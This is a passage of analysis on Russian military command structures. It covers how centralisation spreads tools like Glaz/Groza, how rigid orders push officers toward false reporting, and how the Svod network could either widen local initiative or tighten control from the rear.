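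Centralisation has also helped Russia at times. NATO C2COE thinks the army is poor at learning lessons across all its units, but agrees with CSIS that the army quickly spreads a tool that has proved useful. The ministry can put Glaz/Groza into every artillery school without having to persuade each brigade separately.

The three causes can also make one another worse. A junior officer who is not allowed to change a failing plan has a strong reason to report that it is succeeding. His superiors then base their next order on his report, and a better network delivers both the false report and the order more quickly.

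Svod could loosen this arrangement, because even enlisted soldiers can use it if they have a suitable device. A platoon leader who sees an enemy column on his map could act without waiting for orders. But a general in the rear could follow the same platoon on his screen and direct it himself. Shcherbinin's promise that the commander will keep making the decisions would hold in either case.
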